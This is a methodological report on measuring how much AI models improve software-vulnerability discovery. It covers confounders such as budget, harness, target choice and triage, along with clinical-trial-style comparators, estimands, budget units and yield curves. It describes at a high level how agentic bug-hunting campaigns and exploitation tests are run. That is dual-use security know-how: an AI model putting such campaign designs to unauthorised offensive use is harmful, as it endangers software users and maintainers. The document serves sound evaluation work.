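# Compute-matched comparisons for measuring uplift in AI vulnerability discovery

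## What AI vulnerability discovery is and why counts of bugs are hard to compare

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of an AI model, usually a large language model working as an agent with tools, to search software for security flaws that the software's developers do not know about. AI companies tend to report the results as a count of flaws. A newer model may produce a higher count than an older one because it is better at finding flaws, or because the people running it spent more money, built better tools around it, searched weaker software or checked more of its output. A compute-matched comparison is meant to separate these causes by giving every model the same budget, measured in the same unit. It estimates uplift, which is the gain in a stated outcome over a stated alternative.

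### What counts as a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker could use to break a security guarantee, such as the guarantee that a stranger cannot read a user's files or crash a company's server. The *vulnerability* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions, including "the inability to withstand adversity". The most useful definition for counting is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), because that program runs the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. It requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

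Counting vulnerabilities takes judgement even when the term has been defined. Under the CVE rules, two flaws are separate if developers can fix them independently. If one flaw does damage only when another occurs, the pair counts as one. Several products that use the same faulty code share one identifier, while products that contain the same mistake in separate code should each get their own. The rules leave hard cases to the discretion of whoever assigns the identifier, so two teams applying them in good faith can reach different totals for the same set of defects.

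Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day while the software's developers are unaware of it, and an N-day once it is public but many systems still lack the fix.

### Discovery, exploitation, recognition and patching

Vulnerability discovery means searching a body of code and finding a flaw that nobody pointed out. Writing an exploit is a separate task, in which a known flaw is turned into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team re-ran the experiment with Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The experiment started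 from known vulnerabilities, so it measured exploitation and can't be used to compare how well the two models find flaws.

Recognising a flaw is also easier than discovering it. A model that is given one faulty function and asked what is wrong with it has almost nothing left to search. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of what discovery agents cost to run, accounts for this by logging whatever it supplies to its agents as "provided", so that they get no credit for discovering it. The agents get the source code, the program and a named entry point, but no description of the flaw.

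Patching means repairing the flaw, and a high pass rate can overstate a model's ability to do it. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a budget of at most $5 per task, passed 97.3% of the tasks in an earlier repair benchmark. It also warns that a patch can pass by suppressing only the crash under test, that it can break normal functions, and that a model may be repeating a public fix from its training data.

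These skills do not advance together. In May 2025 *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built on 25 real systems, found that agents were strong at exploiting and patching flaws but still had difficulty detecting new ones. Less than a year later, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The two results do not make a trend, because the tasks differed and the bar for a successful exploit probably did too. Still, they are a good reason to check which skill a score measures.

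### One campaign from start to finish

A campaign is one complete search of one target by one model and one harness within a set budget. The harness, or scaffold, is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the context it receives and the loop that keeps it running. (The word has an older meaning in software testing, where a harness is a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a discovery benchmark, uses it in that sense.)

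Carlini and colleagues describe how they searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They start a container, a sealed-off computing environment without internet access, and put the program and its source code inside. The model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to hold interesting bugs. The harness then launches one agent per file, starting with the highest scores, so that hundreds of agents are less likely to report the same bug. The prompt is little more than "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Each agent reads code, guesses where a bug might be, and runs the program to check. Cloudflare, a network company with early access to Mythos Preview, describes the same loop, in which the model writes code that should trigger the suspected bug, runs it, and revises its guess if nothing happens.

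When an agent finds a possible vulnerability, it writes a candidate report, which is an unchecked claim. Triage means checking these reports, removing duplicates and ranking the rest. In Anthropic's procedure, a fresh agent first assesses whether each report is real and interesting, and human specialists then validate the most severe ones before the software's maintainers learn of them. A confirmed finding is a report that passes the stated check and doesn't duplicate another.

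The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. It involved two coding errors, but the second could not be reached without the first, so the flaw would count once under the CVE rules. The run that found it cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding the flaw because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

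Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how much triage matters. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gives a figure for each stage.

| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Candidate reports, all severities | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had then assessed | 1,752 |
| Valid on assessment | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

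Any of these could be reported as the headline figure. Triage did not confirm 9.4% of the assessed reports, which is the false-report rate. The other 4,450 reports rated high or critical were still waiting to be assessed. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The gap between two models can also depend on whether reports are counted before or after validation and the removal of duplicates. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) ran 84 campaigns, in which seven models each searched the same 12 targets on equal budgets. The two strongest models submitted 203 reports, about 1.5 times the 131 submitted by the other five together. After validation and the removal of duplicates, the totals were 172 and 76, a ratio of more than two to one. Most of the reports removed from the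 strongest two models' total were real bugs they had already reported, whereas most of those removed from the others' total had failed validation.

### Tokens and prices

Budgets are usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly four characters of English. The model receives input tokens and generates output tokens, which include hidden reasoning that the user still pays for.

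Providers charge per million tokens, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. After an initial period of free credits, participants in Anthropic's restricted program were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model as of November 2026. A run that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $75 at the Mythos Preview price and $24 at the Fable 5.2 price.

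Two campaigns can use the same number of tokens and differ severalfold in dollar cost. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. If 1.8 million of those input tokens come from the cache, at $0.20 per million, the Fable run costs about $10. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a half-price rate for work that can wait in a batch. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, as OpenAI notes, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and some write far more than others.

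### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement gave access to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it limited access because of a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers would do great damage with such a model if defenders did not get a head start. Sceptics replied that cheaper models could find the same bugs. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, written for AISLE, a company with a rival discovery system, Fort reported that small open models recovered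 much of the same analysis once his team had isolated the relevant code. He argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) later described workflows in which general-purpose models without Mythos's security skills found real vulnerabilities in kernels, firmware, drivers and web applications. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also raised the possibility that the jump in findings came partly from a jump in spending.

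### Four confounders

A confounder is a difference between the compared groups that also affects the outcome, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect under study. Four confounders matter most for bug counts. In each invented example below, the count doubles while the model stays the same.

- Budget. A team runs a model 100 times on an image library and confirms 10 vulnerabilities. The next month it pays for 400 runs and confirms 20.
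- Harness. With only source code to read, the model yields 10 confirmed findings. An engineer adds a debugger and a working copy of the program, and the same token budget yields 20.
- Target choice. The model yields 10 findings in a web server that specialists have audited for two decades. In a server of similar size that nobody has audited, it yields 20.
- Triage effort. The model submits 60 candidate reports, and an analyst with two free days checks 15 and confirms 10. A colleague joins, they get through 30, and the count is 20.

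The number of bugs a model finds depends on its token budget. In the Windows kernel study, the most productive model, which the paper labels Sol, had found 51 unique bugs after 1 million output tokens per campaign and 116 after 3 million. Another model, Grok, found 18 in its first million, 6 in its second and 1 in its third. Because the gain from extra budget differs so much between models, no single correction factor can repair an unmatched comparison.

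Developing a harness can take a lot of compute. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) mentions a project that searched automatically for better harnesses and used 192 graphics processors for seven days on a browser target. Counting only the tokens in the final campaign would miss that compute. Smaller changes, such as adding a sentence to the prompt, take little compute but may also matter. For example, the instructions in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* tell the model not to stop after its first vulnerability.

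Published bug counts often differ for several reasons besides the model. Anthropic's May update reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, all of which it fixed. That is more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The update gives no budget, harness or triage hours for either search. The browser version also changed, and the later search may have been harder because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs found earlier. The model may well account for most of the gap, but the two counts alone cannot show how much.

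### What depends on the answer

Keeping a model from the public is a sensible precaution if finding the bugs depends on that model. If an older model with a bigger budget or a better harness finds the same bugs, the restriction does little to hinder a well-funded attacker, and defenders outside the access program go without a useful tool. The question of whether to restrict access arises with each release. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, but its safeguards route many security queries to less capable models, and security teams must apply for fuller access.

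In the Windows kernel study, DeepSeek had the lowest cost per unique bug, at $11 for each of its 19, while Sol found 116 at about $37 each. DeepSeek is the better choice for a defender who wants a few bugs at low cost, but Sol is better for finding as many as possible. Buying either may be a mistake if nobody has time to read the reports. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that as AI makes candidate reports cheap to produce, the bottleneck moves to validating, triaging and patching them, especially in open-source projects whose maintainers have no extra time.

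A count of vulnerabilities found at one budget is a weak guide to danger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model's results on simulated network attacks were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most the institute tried, so a test with a small budget may understate what a well-funded attacker could do. A count can also overstate the danger, because some flaws may be too hard to exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploitation concerned Anthropic most in its internal testing. Yet after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but had not managed to exploit any of them, because of the kernel's layered defences. Its successful Linux attacks all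 required an ordinary user's access to the machine first.

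## Stating the question and choosing what to compare against

Before a team runs any campaigns, it has to decide what to compare the new model with, because that choice can change the answer completely. People use "uplift" for both the improvement over working without a model and the improvement over an earlier model, and a new model may help a person a great deal while being hardly better than the one they used last year.

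### Three kinds of uplift

Human uplift is how much better a person does with an AI than without one. Model uplift is how much better a new model does than an existing model with the same harness, budget and targets. System uplift is how much better a new system (model, harness and triage) does than an existing system.

Take an invented example. Testers who spend a week on a codebase confirm 4 vulnerabilities on average without AI, 14 with last year's model and 15 with this year's. This year's model has a human uplift of 11 and a model uplift of 1. Its developer could truthfully announce that testers find almost four times as many vulnerabilities with the new model, but the old model already supplied nearly all of that gain. In general:

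gain of new over nothing = gain of old over nothing + gain of new over old

Here that is 11 = 10 + 1. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025) uses the same identity for drugs, with a placebo as the baseline instead of nothing. The identity holds only if all three gains refer to the same people, targets and conditions, so subtracting one company's published figure from another's does not give a model uplift.

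Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, measured human uplift in penetration testing, which is an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. Testers can't attack the same network twice without remembering the first attempt, so the researchers sorted 40 testers into 20 pairs, mainly by experience. They randomly assigned one member of each pair to use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the other to work without a language model. After eight hours, the testers with AI had 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 for those without, and the tester with AI had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. This is a large human uplift, but the study tested only one model, so it doesn't measure model uplift.

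Yu and colleagues also ran the model once on its own, on the same network, and it produced 22 findings. Testers with AI had 9.7 more findings than testers without it but 6.7 fewer than the model alone. A single autonomous run is weak evidence, and comparing totals misses an important difference. The model never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 assisted testers had findings there.

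Some studies that look like tests of human uplift lack the comparison needed to measure it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave an AI framework to one person with no hacking experience and ranked the results against those of teams in a hacking competition. The ranking doesn't show how well that person, who had a background in systems engineering, would have done without the framework.

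System uplift raises a different difficulty, because the gain from a new model can depend on the harness, and vice versa. Suppose an old model yields 10 confirmed findings in an old harness and 18 in a new one, while a new model yields 12 in the old harness and 30 in the new one. Replacing both gives a system uplift of 20. The model uplift is 2 in the old harness and 12 in the new one, and both figures are correct. Someone buying the model and harness together needs only the system uplift, but anyone making a claim about the model has to name the harness.

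### What the 2026 guidelines do with the word

Definitions of uplift also conflict in the research literature. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, begins by collecting examples. A paper from RAND, a research organisation, defines uplift as any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British AI Security Institute frames uplift studies around what bad actors could do. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means model uplift, a change in performance from one model version to the next.

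The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because the word assumes an improvement, and prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. In the penetration-testing study, for example, access to AI raised the number of findings, but it also raised the number of actions against systems outside the authorised scope from 8 to 505, with four testers responsible for most of them. Anyone who keeps the word "uplift" should at least allow for negative values, which might occur if a newer model had stricter safeguards and refused more of the work.

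The guidelines also offer a template for a well-scoped claim, covering the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual, the study period and the point beyond which more evidence is needed. The penetration-testing result fits much of this template. Among 40 recruited testers on one test network, access to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised mean findings by 9.7 over eight hours, compared with a ban on language models. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity flaws does not fit because it includes no counterfactual.

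The guidelines cover studies of people and exclude those that only score a model's output. A comparison between two models is therefore outside their formal scope, though the template works just as well with a model in place of AI access. Nobody has yet run a pilot to test whether following the guidelines improves a study.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that its team gave up on statistical power and formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies after trying a protocol on volunteers. The team argues that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice and would learn more from a rich description of how AI changes what people do. This may be right for laboratory work with a handful of volunteers, but it is less convincing for vulnerability discovery. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release was close to a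 go/no-go choice, and a team can repeat a campaign hundreds of times without recruiting anyone.

### Possible comparators and the decisions they serve

Each plausible comparator answers a different question, so the decision at hand should pick the comparator.

| Comparator | Question | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | What does AI add to a person's work? | Whether to give a security team AI, or whether public access makes novices more dangerous |
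| Fuzzers and static analysers | Does the model find what existing automatic tools miss? | Whether to add AI to a testing programme |
| Previous frontier model | What did the new release add? | Whether to upgrade, or whether a release needs new restrictions |
| Best open-weight model | What does the model add to what anyone can download? | Whether restricting it keeps anything from attackers |
| Human experts | Does the model do better than specialists for the same money? | Whether to buy model time or hire people |

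"No tool" makes sense as a comparator only when a person is doing the work. When a model runs a campaign alone, the arm with no tool necessarily finds nothing, so every confirmed finding counts as uplift. Even with people, it is getting harder to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that control groups usually keep ordinary internet access. Search engines now include AI in their results, and participants can consult a commercial model after hours. Both give the control group some of the treatment and so tend to shrink the measured uplift.

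A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes, while a static analyser inspects the code without running it. Many software projects already use both, so they are the natural baseline for a maintainer deciding whether AI is worth paying for. These tools use processor time rather than tokens, so a fair comparison has to convert both budgets into dollars or hours.

Whether to compare a new model against the previous frontier model or the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) matters most for decisions about access. The new model may be far ahead of every open-weight model but only slightly ahead of an older commercial one. If attackers can rent the older model, restricting the new one denies them only that slight improvement. Access decisions should therefore compare the new model against the best-performing alternative available.

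Evaluators who compare a model with "human experts" need to describe which experts they mean. Yu and colleagues also scored each tester's findings by severity. The model alone scored 76, well above the mean of about 27 for testers without AI, but one of those testers scored 158, the highest in the study.

### Why drug trials use active comparators

An active comparator is a control arm that receives the best existing alternative instead of no treatment. Drug regulators' main text on choosing a control is FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of a guideline from ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation. A control group's purpose, according to the guideline, is to show what would have happened to the patients without the new treatment or with a different one. The guideline describes five kinds of control: a placebo,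 no treatment, another dose of the same drug, an active drug already known to work, and an external control, meaning patients from outside the trial, often from years earlier.

The guideline gives ethical, practical and scientific reasons for choosing an active drug as the comparison. Where a treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm, doctors usually cannot give patients a placebo. Patients and physicians are also more willing to join a trial in which everyone receives an active drug. And a trial against placebo gives little information about which of two working drugs is better. Comparing results from separate placebo trials does not reliably show this either, because the trials' conditions may have differed.

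The ethical reason hardly applies to software, since searching a codebase with the weaker model doesn't harm anyone, but the scientific reason applies fully. Two companies can each show that their model finds bugs, using their own targets and budgets, and a buyer still can't tell which model to use.

An active comparator has drawbacks. The difference between two working drugs is smaller than the difference between a drug and a placebo, so the trial needs more patients. The trial also doesn't directly measure either drug's absolute effect, and the two drugs will look alike if neither works under its conditions. Assay sensitivity is the guideline's term for the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Among the designs the guideline tabulates, only those with both a placebo and an active control can measure the absolute effect and also compare the therapies.

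A vulnerability study can copy that design by adding a third arm that is expected to do badly, such as a much older model. If the study cannot distinguish the two strong models from the weak one, its failure to distinguish the strong models from each other is little evidence that they perform equally well. Running each model at several budgets corresponds to the guideline's dose-response design.

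A developer that compares its new model's vulnerability count with an older model's published count is using an external control. The FDA guidance would limit that design to cases where the effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable, and it warns that such trials tend to overestimate how well the new treatment works. Mozilla's tenfold jump in Firefox findings is dramatic, but nobody could have predicted how many vulnerabilities the older model would have found in the later version of Firefox.

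### How a weak comparator biases a trial

An active comparator helps only if it gets a fair chance. According to the FDA guidance, the dose, the choice of patients, and the choice and timing of outcomes can each bias a trial. A control drug may do worse simply because its dose was too low. Under the guidance, beating an underdosed control still shows that a new drug works, but not that it is better than the control.

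Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined this in head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. For 30 company-funded trials, they masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts, and two physicians who did not know the sponsors judged which drug came out ahead. The physicians favored the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. The three results in the title form a circle, so they cannot all be true if the drugs are ranked on a single scale.

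Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for anything that might have favoured the sponsor, and repeatedly found problems with dosing. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded the most effective dose of 20 mg. Trials of clozapine in patients who had not responded to treatment often kept the mean dose below 400 mg, though other studies had found doses of 600 mg or more highly effective. Some trials instead allowed too high a dose of risperidone, up to 12 mg, where side effects increase but the benefit does not. Its manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 mg. Some drugs also need a slow build-up to the full dose, which puts them at a disadvantage in a short trial.

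Most of these choices were subtle, and Heres and colleagues say there is no proof that any of them changed a result. The pattern across 30 trials is strong evidence that sponsorship and outcome are correlated, but weaker evidence about why, since selective reporting could produce much of the same pattern.

Giving the older model a small budget is like testing a new drug against an underdosed alternative. In the Windows kernel study, comparing Sol at 1 million output tokens per campaign with Sol at 3 million would show a 2.3-fold uplift, even though both runs use the same model.

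A poor harness biases the comparison in the same way but is harder to notice. If engineers spend weeks tuning prompts and tools to the new model and then run the old model with them, the old model is at a disadvantage even if it gets the same compute. A time limit can handicap a slow model, much as a short trial handicaps a drug that takes time to build up. The choice of target can also favour the new model. The FDA guidance warns that a trial favours the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Firefox 150 poses a similar problem for Opus 4.6, because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus found in an earlier version. Running both models on Firefox 150 would therefore favour Mythos Preview, even though it would look fair.

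This can happen without bad faith, because a developer knows its newest model best and has much more reason to tune it than last year's model.

### Writing down the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) introduced the idea into drug regulation because people were misreading reported treatment effects. It separates the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). The estimand comes first, because a team that starts from the data it already has may precisely estimate the wrong quantity.

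ICH defines an estimand by its treatments, population, variable and population-level summary. It also requires a decision about how to handle intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment, such as a patient stopping the drug, that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. The table fills in each part for an invented comparison of a new model, B, with an older model, A.

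| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The conditions under comparison | Model B against model A, each in a harness that received the same tuning effort, with at most 3 million output tokens per campaign |
| Population | What the answer applies to | Open-source C libraries that parse untrusted files, at the version current on a fixed date |
| Variable | What the team records for each campaign | Confirmed findings of high or critical severity |
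| Intercurrent events | What to do when something interrupts the treatment | If safeguards refuse a request or pass it to a weaker model, count whatever the campaign still finds |
| Population-level summary | The number that compares the arms | B's mean findings per campaign divided by A's |

Intercurrent events may look like a technicality, but they can decide the result when a model's safeguards reroute security queries, as Fable 5.2's do. ICH describes five strategies for such events, and each turns the comparison into a different question:

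- Treatment policy: count every finding, whichever model produced it. This estimates what an ordinary customer would get.
- Hypothetical: estimate what the model would have found with no safeguards in the way. This suits a question about danger, or about security teams with fuller access.
- Composite: score a campaign as a failure, with zero findings, if the safeguards step in.
- While on treatment: count only the findings made before the safeguards step in.
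- Principal stratum: compare the models only on targets that neither would refuse to search.

For the last strategy, ICH warns against simply comparing the patients who finished on one drug with those who finished on the other, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. Similarly, the campaigns that model A completed may involve easier or more innocent-looking targets than those that model B completed.

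ICH also separates intercurrent events from missing data. A refusal is an intercurrent event. It is part of what the model does, and the estimand has to specify how it is handled. A candidate report that nobody has had time to triage is missing data, because the variable has a value that the team does not know yet. The analysis has to account for that.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

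Once the estimand is fixed, a study can address three questions about it. For simplicity, let the summary be the difference D, the new model's mean yield minus the comparator's. Let the margin δ be the largest difference that still counts as unimportant.

- Superiority asks whether D is greater than 0.
- Non-inferiority asks whether D is greater than −δ, so that the new model is at worst slightly behind.
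- Equivalence asks whether D lies between −δ and δ.

The same questions apply when someone claims that an older or cheaper model is no worse than the new one. That claim needs its own test, with a chosen margin δ, because failing to show superiority does not establish equivalence. A small or noisy study may fail to show superiority even when the new model is better. Under the 2026 guidelines for AI trials, researchers should state in the abstract which of these questions they are asking, or say that the study is exploratory.

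The parties to the Mythos Preview dispute are making different kinds of claim. Anthropic claims superiority when it describes a leap in ability. Fort's claim about small open models is close to non-inferiority but weaker, because recovering "much of" an analysis sets no margin and his test measured recognition, not discovery. His further argument about the system implies something close to equivalence, since it suggests that swapping models in a good harness should barely change the yield. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* makes a claim about general-purpose models against nothing. Epoch AI raised the possibility that spending explains part of the jump, which questions whether the older models were given a large enough budget and does not assert superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

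Some of these claims can be true together. If the new model finds 100 vulnerabilities, the old one finds 95, and the margin is 10, the new model is superior and the old model is non-inferior. The two sides would then disagree only about whether five more vulnerabilities justify a restriction.

The two kinds of claim are also prone to different errors. A weak comparator makes superiority easier to show, while anything that makes the arms look alike makes non-inferiority easier to show. ICH warns that a treatment-policy estimand can make the arms look alike when patients in both stop their assigned drug or take another. The same could happen in a study of two commercial models whose safeguards both pass most security queries to the same weaker model. That third model would do much of the work in each arm, so the two commercial models could look equivalent even if they were very different.

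## Matching the budget

A compute-matched comparison gives every model the same budget, but budgets equal in one unit usually differ in another. In the Windows kernel study, a campaign of 3 million output tokens cost about $360 with one model and about $17 with another. The choice of unit can therefore affect which model performs better, so a team should choose the unit that fits its decision.

### Six units

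| Unit | What it favours | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Large, expensive models, and agents that read a lot but write little | Which model makes better use of the same amount of reasoning |
| All tokens | Agents that keep a short history | How models have changed over time in one fixed harness |
| Dollars at list price | Cheap models | What to buy, or what an attacker with a given sum could do |
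| Wall-clock time | Models on fast servers, and harnesses that run many agents at once | What to use before a release or during an incident |
| Number of runs | Models that do more in each run, whatever it costs | How much to expect from a single attempt |
| Computing operations | Small or efficient models | What someone could do with a fixed stock of chips |

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* measures the budget in output tokens, including hidden reasoning. It argues that output tokens count a model's own work in the same unit for every provider, whereas running time depends on the provider's servers and input tokens depend on caching. The unit still varies between models, because they split text into different numbers of tokens and a large model does far more computation per token than a small one. Models also used the same allowance differently.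 Sol ran about 13,300 experiments on the test machines, while Grok ran about 1,400 and mostly read code.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute (AISI), counts input and output tokens together. This total is much larger than the output count alone, because an agent rereads its history at every step. A run that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 counts as 2.2 million. If the same ratio held in the Windows kernel study, its 3 million output tokens would correspond to 33 million total tokens. AISI's count also gives cheap cached text the same weight as new text, which penalises agents that keep a long history.

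For dollars, Pesoli gives a simple formula:

cost = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tools

The token counts are averages per run, and "tools" includes sandboxes and storage. Opus 4.6 costs $5 for a million tokens of input and $25 for a million of output, so a thousand runs that each read 2 million tokens and write 200,000 would cost $15,000. The same runs would cost $3,000 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5. Caching and batch discounts lower the bill, while faster service can raise it.

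Dollars are the natural unit for a buyer, but a dollar-matched result goes out of date when a provider changes its prices. A team can recalculate the result if it has logged input, cached input and output tokens separately. The log should include any helper models. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* tested a tool that uses a second model to compress an agent's history, and one agent's ten tasks cost $11.26 with the tool and $8.58 without it. Pesoli's fuller cost model also includes checking reports. If each check took an hour at $100 (invented figures), checking a report would cost about three times as much as the tokens Sol used per report.

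Wall-clock time matters most to someone with a deadline. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested security products on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. The static analyser from Snyk, which employs all the researchers, scanned everything in 8 minutes. Six AI configurations that met the same scoring rules took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. The AI times include delays in a gateway that carried all the model traffic, so they would change with a different set-up.

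Matching the number of runs is easy, but it can leave a large difference in spending. Carlini and colleagues gave three models one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the lowest tier 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers, a handful in the next two, and ten in the top tier, where the attacker takes full control of the program. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so its runs would have cost five times as much even if they used the same number of tokens. A bigger budget for Opus 4.6 might have closed the gap in minor crashes, but budget is less likely to explain the ten top-tier results, since Opus 4.6 got past the second tier only once in roughly 7,000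 runs.

Computing operations are the unit closest to the literal meaning of "compute". A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses to process that token. Companies rarely publish how many parameters these are for closed models, so outsiders can use this unit only for open-weight ones.

### A yield curve instead of a single score

A yield curve, Y(b), is the number of confirmed findings that a model has made by the time it has spent b. To draw one, a team notes how much each campaign had spent when the agent first reported each finding. A single long campaign then gives every point on the curve up to its cap. The uplift of a new model over an old one, as a ratio, is:

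uplift at b = Y(b) for the new model ÷ Y(b) for the old model

This ratio can change a great deal with b. In the Windows kernel study, Sol had found 2.8 times as many bugs as Grok after 1 million output tokens per campaign, 3.0 times as many after 2 million and 4.6 times as many after 3 million. Among the weaker models, Kimi K3 was behind GLM 5.3 by 7 bugs to 8 after 2 million tokens but ahead by 15 to 13 after 3 million, although differences that small could be luck. Reporting results at only one budget would hide these changes.

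The most thorough evidence on how budgets affect scores comes from McFadyen and colleagues. They ran three successive releases from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five general benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts per task in one simple harness, with far more tokens than usual. It received a summary of its earlier work whenever its history grew too long, and it could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, it also received feedback on whether each answer was right. The researchers added AISI's existing data, which included results for Mythos Preview, from two cybersecurity tests. One test covered ten models and the other covered five.

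| Benchmark | Typical published budget | Cap in the study | Mean gain from the extra budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16M tokens | 30M | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points |
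| 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges | – | 50M | – |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step simulated network attack) | – | 100M | – |

The gains from a larger budget vary too much between benchmarks for one general correction. HealthBench scores hardly changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, while a tenfold increase added almost 12 points on FrontierMath.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve had levelled off by the cap:

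g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The growth rate g is the recent rate of improvement, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench, but none had on TerminalBench, and all ten were still improving on the hacking challenges at 50 million tokens. On the simulated network attack, three of the five models were still improving. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could not get any further. The newest, Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but it had already completed most of the steps.

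One or two late successes can change the rule's result. With 71 hacking challenges and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, where the study used 12 problems, one late success is enough. A flat curve can also mean that the agents stopped early. The harness ended a run when the model kept giving the same answer, and most unsolved runs on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended that way, before they had used all their tokens.

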